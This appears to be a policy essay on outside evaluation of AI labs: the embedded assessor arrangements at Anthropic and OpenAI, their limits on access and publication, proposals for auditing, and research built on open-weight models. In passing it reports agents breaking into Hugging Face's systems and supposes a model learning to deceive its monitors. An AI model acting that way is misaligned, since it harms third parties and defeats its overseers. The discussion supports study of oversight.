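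Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. This defence is reasonable, but it means readers must now trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer. It still falls short of the first premise of the argument for sharing, because only METR has checked Anthropic's claim and nobody outside can check METR's.

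On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations, each with its own task and terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

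| Team | What it studies | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | About as much as Anthropic's risk assessors, but normally not the architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
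| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring | Agreed access, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | The internals of models in training |

As a group, OpenAI's assessors can see much more than anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Depending on the task, OpenAI offers them checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the people who did the work. But only Goodfire's task centres on the internals of the networks, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

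OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out in September for outside assessments included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use in the meantime, but is harder to justify for a finding about how a model works. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

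One of Apollo's terms creates a conflict between the authors' roles as informants and gatekeepers. Suppose an OpenAI employee mentions over lunch that the team abandoned a training run because the model had learned to deceive its monitors. Apollo can follow this up, but it can't publish what the employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it also gives the company most control over knowledge that exists only in people's heads, for which an outsider depends most on informants.

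The choice of informants is also restricted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and can choose which of its staff they meet. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

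Critics are right that these terms aren't employee-like access, because employees don't need approval to talk to their colleagues. But the terms are a large improvement on earlier practice. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, before its release.

Time matters because access can produce more material than people can read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones, they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose reports often missed important details or were wrong. The researchers then had to check those reports too, with little time to do it.

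### What the auditing proposals ask for

Two proposals from January 2026 offer a standard for judging these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for testing dangerous abilities. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they receive substantial information and limited access to internals, such as output probabilities. At the highest level, they can read activations, fine-tune the model and get comprehensive information about its training and safeguards. The team suggests this level when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, or when the decision to release it depends on the results.

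Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. Auditors would see model internals, training processes, records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power, and would interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. The lowest matches the best practice of early 2026. The second is a near-term goal for the leading companies, in which auditors would see more secret information and rely less on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

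The proposal's publication terms are closer to what the companies now do. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would read the full version. A regulator who has read the full report can at least tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. Readers don't get that assurance from METR's right to protest or Apollo's right to explain.

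The largest difference is in who chooses and pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues ask for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that don't make them dependent on the company they audit. So far Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, which could make Accenture reluctant to upset Anthropic.

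### Outsiders study what is available

Embedded teams are small, and everyone else works with what the authors have released. In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied how much this affects the questions researchers ask. They chose eight families of open-weight language models and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers mentioning each family, about 550 in all. In 258 of these papers, the research needed the weights. For comparison, they found 137 papers that used closed models, which people can only reach through their developers.

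They sorted the research into eight kinds of use. Five, including compressing a model and combining it with another, were possible only with the weights. Two others, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly needed the weights because companies offer only limited versions of both. The last was prompting, or sending inputs and studying the outputs. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompting.

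Miller and colleagues chose open-model papers that needed weights, so their sample can't show what share of all research needs them. The comparison does show that researchers with closed models asked what the models do, and hardly ever how they do it. This isn't always a loss, since the evidence on white-box tools suggests that prompting can answer many questions about behaviour. But even a study that used only prompts can become impossible to repeat when the company withdraws that version of a closed model.

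GPT-2 is a good example of how a company's release decisions steer research. It accounted for 49 of the 258 cases, although OpenAI published it in 2019 and the sample runs to 2024. OpenAI released no newer language model with open weights until gpt-oss in 2025, so anyone who wanted to look inside an OpenAI language model in those years had to study one from before ChatGPT. The exact number is hard to interpret because the eight families got similar quotas regardless of popularity, but much of what people learned in this period about how language models work inside came from models like GPT-2.

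The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models has since become small. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. So an outsider can now examine the internals of a model that does nearly everything the leading models did half a year earlier. The gap is presumably larger for models that companies use internally before releasing them.

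This short delay weakens the claim that withholding weights keeps dangerous abilities out of circulation for long, but half a year may still be enough to repair many of the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. For explaining a network, the length of the delay matters less than how the two networks differ. If a researcher finds how GLM-5.3 represents a request to break into a computer, somebody with access to OpenAI's weights still has to check whether OpenAI's model, which was built differently, represents it in the same way.
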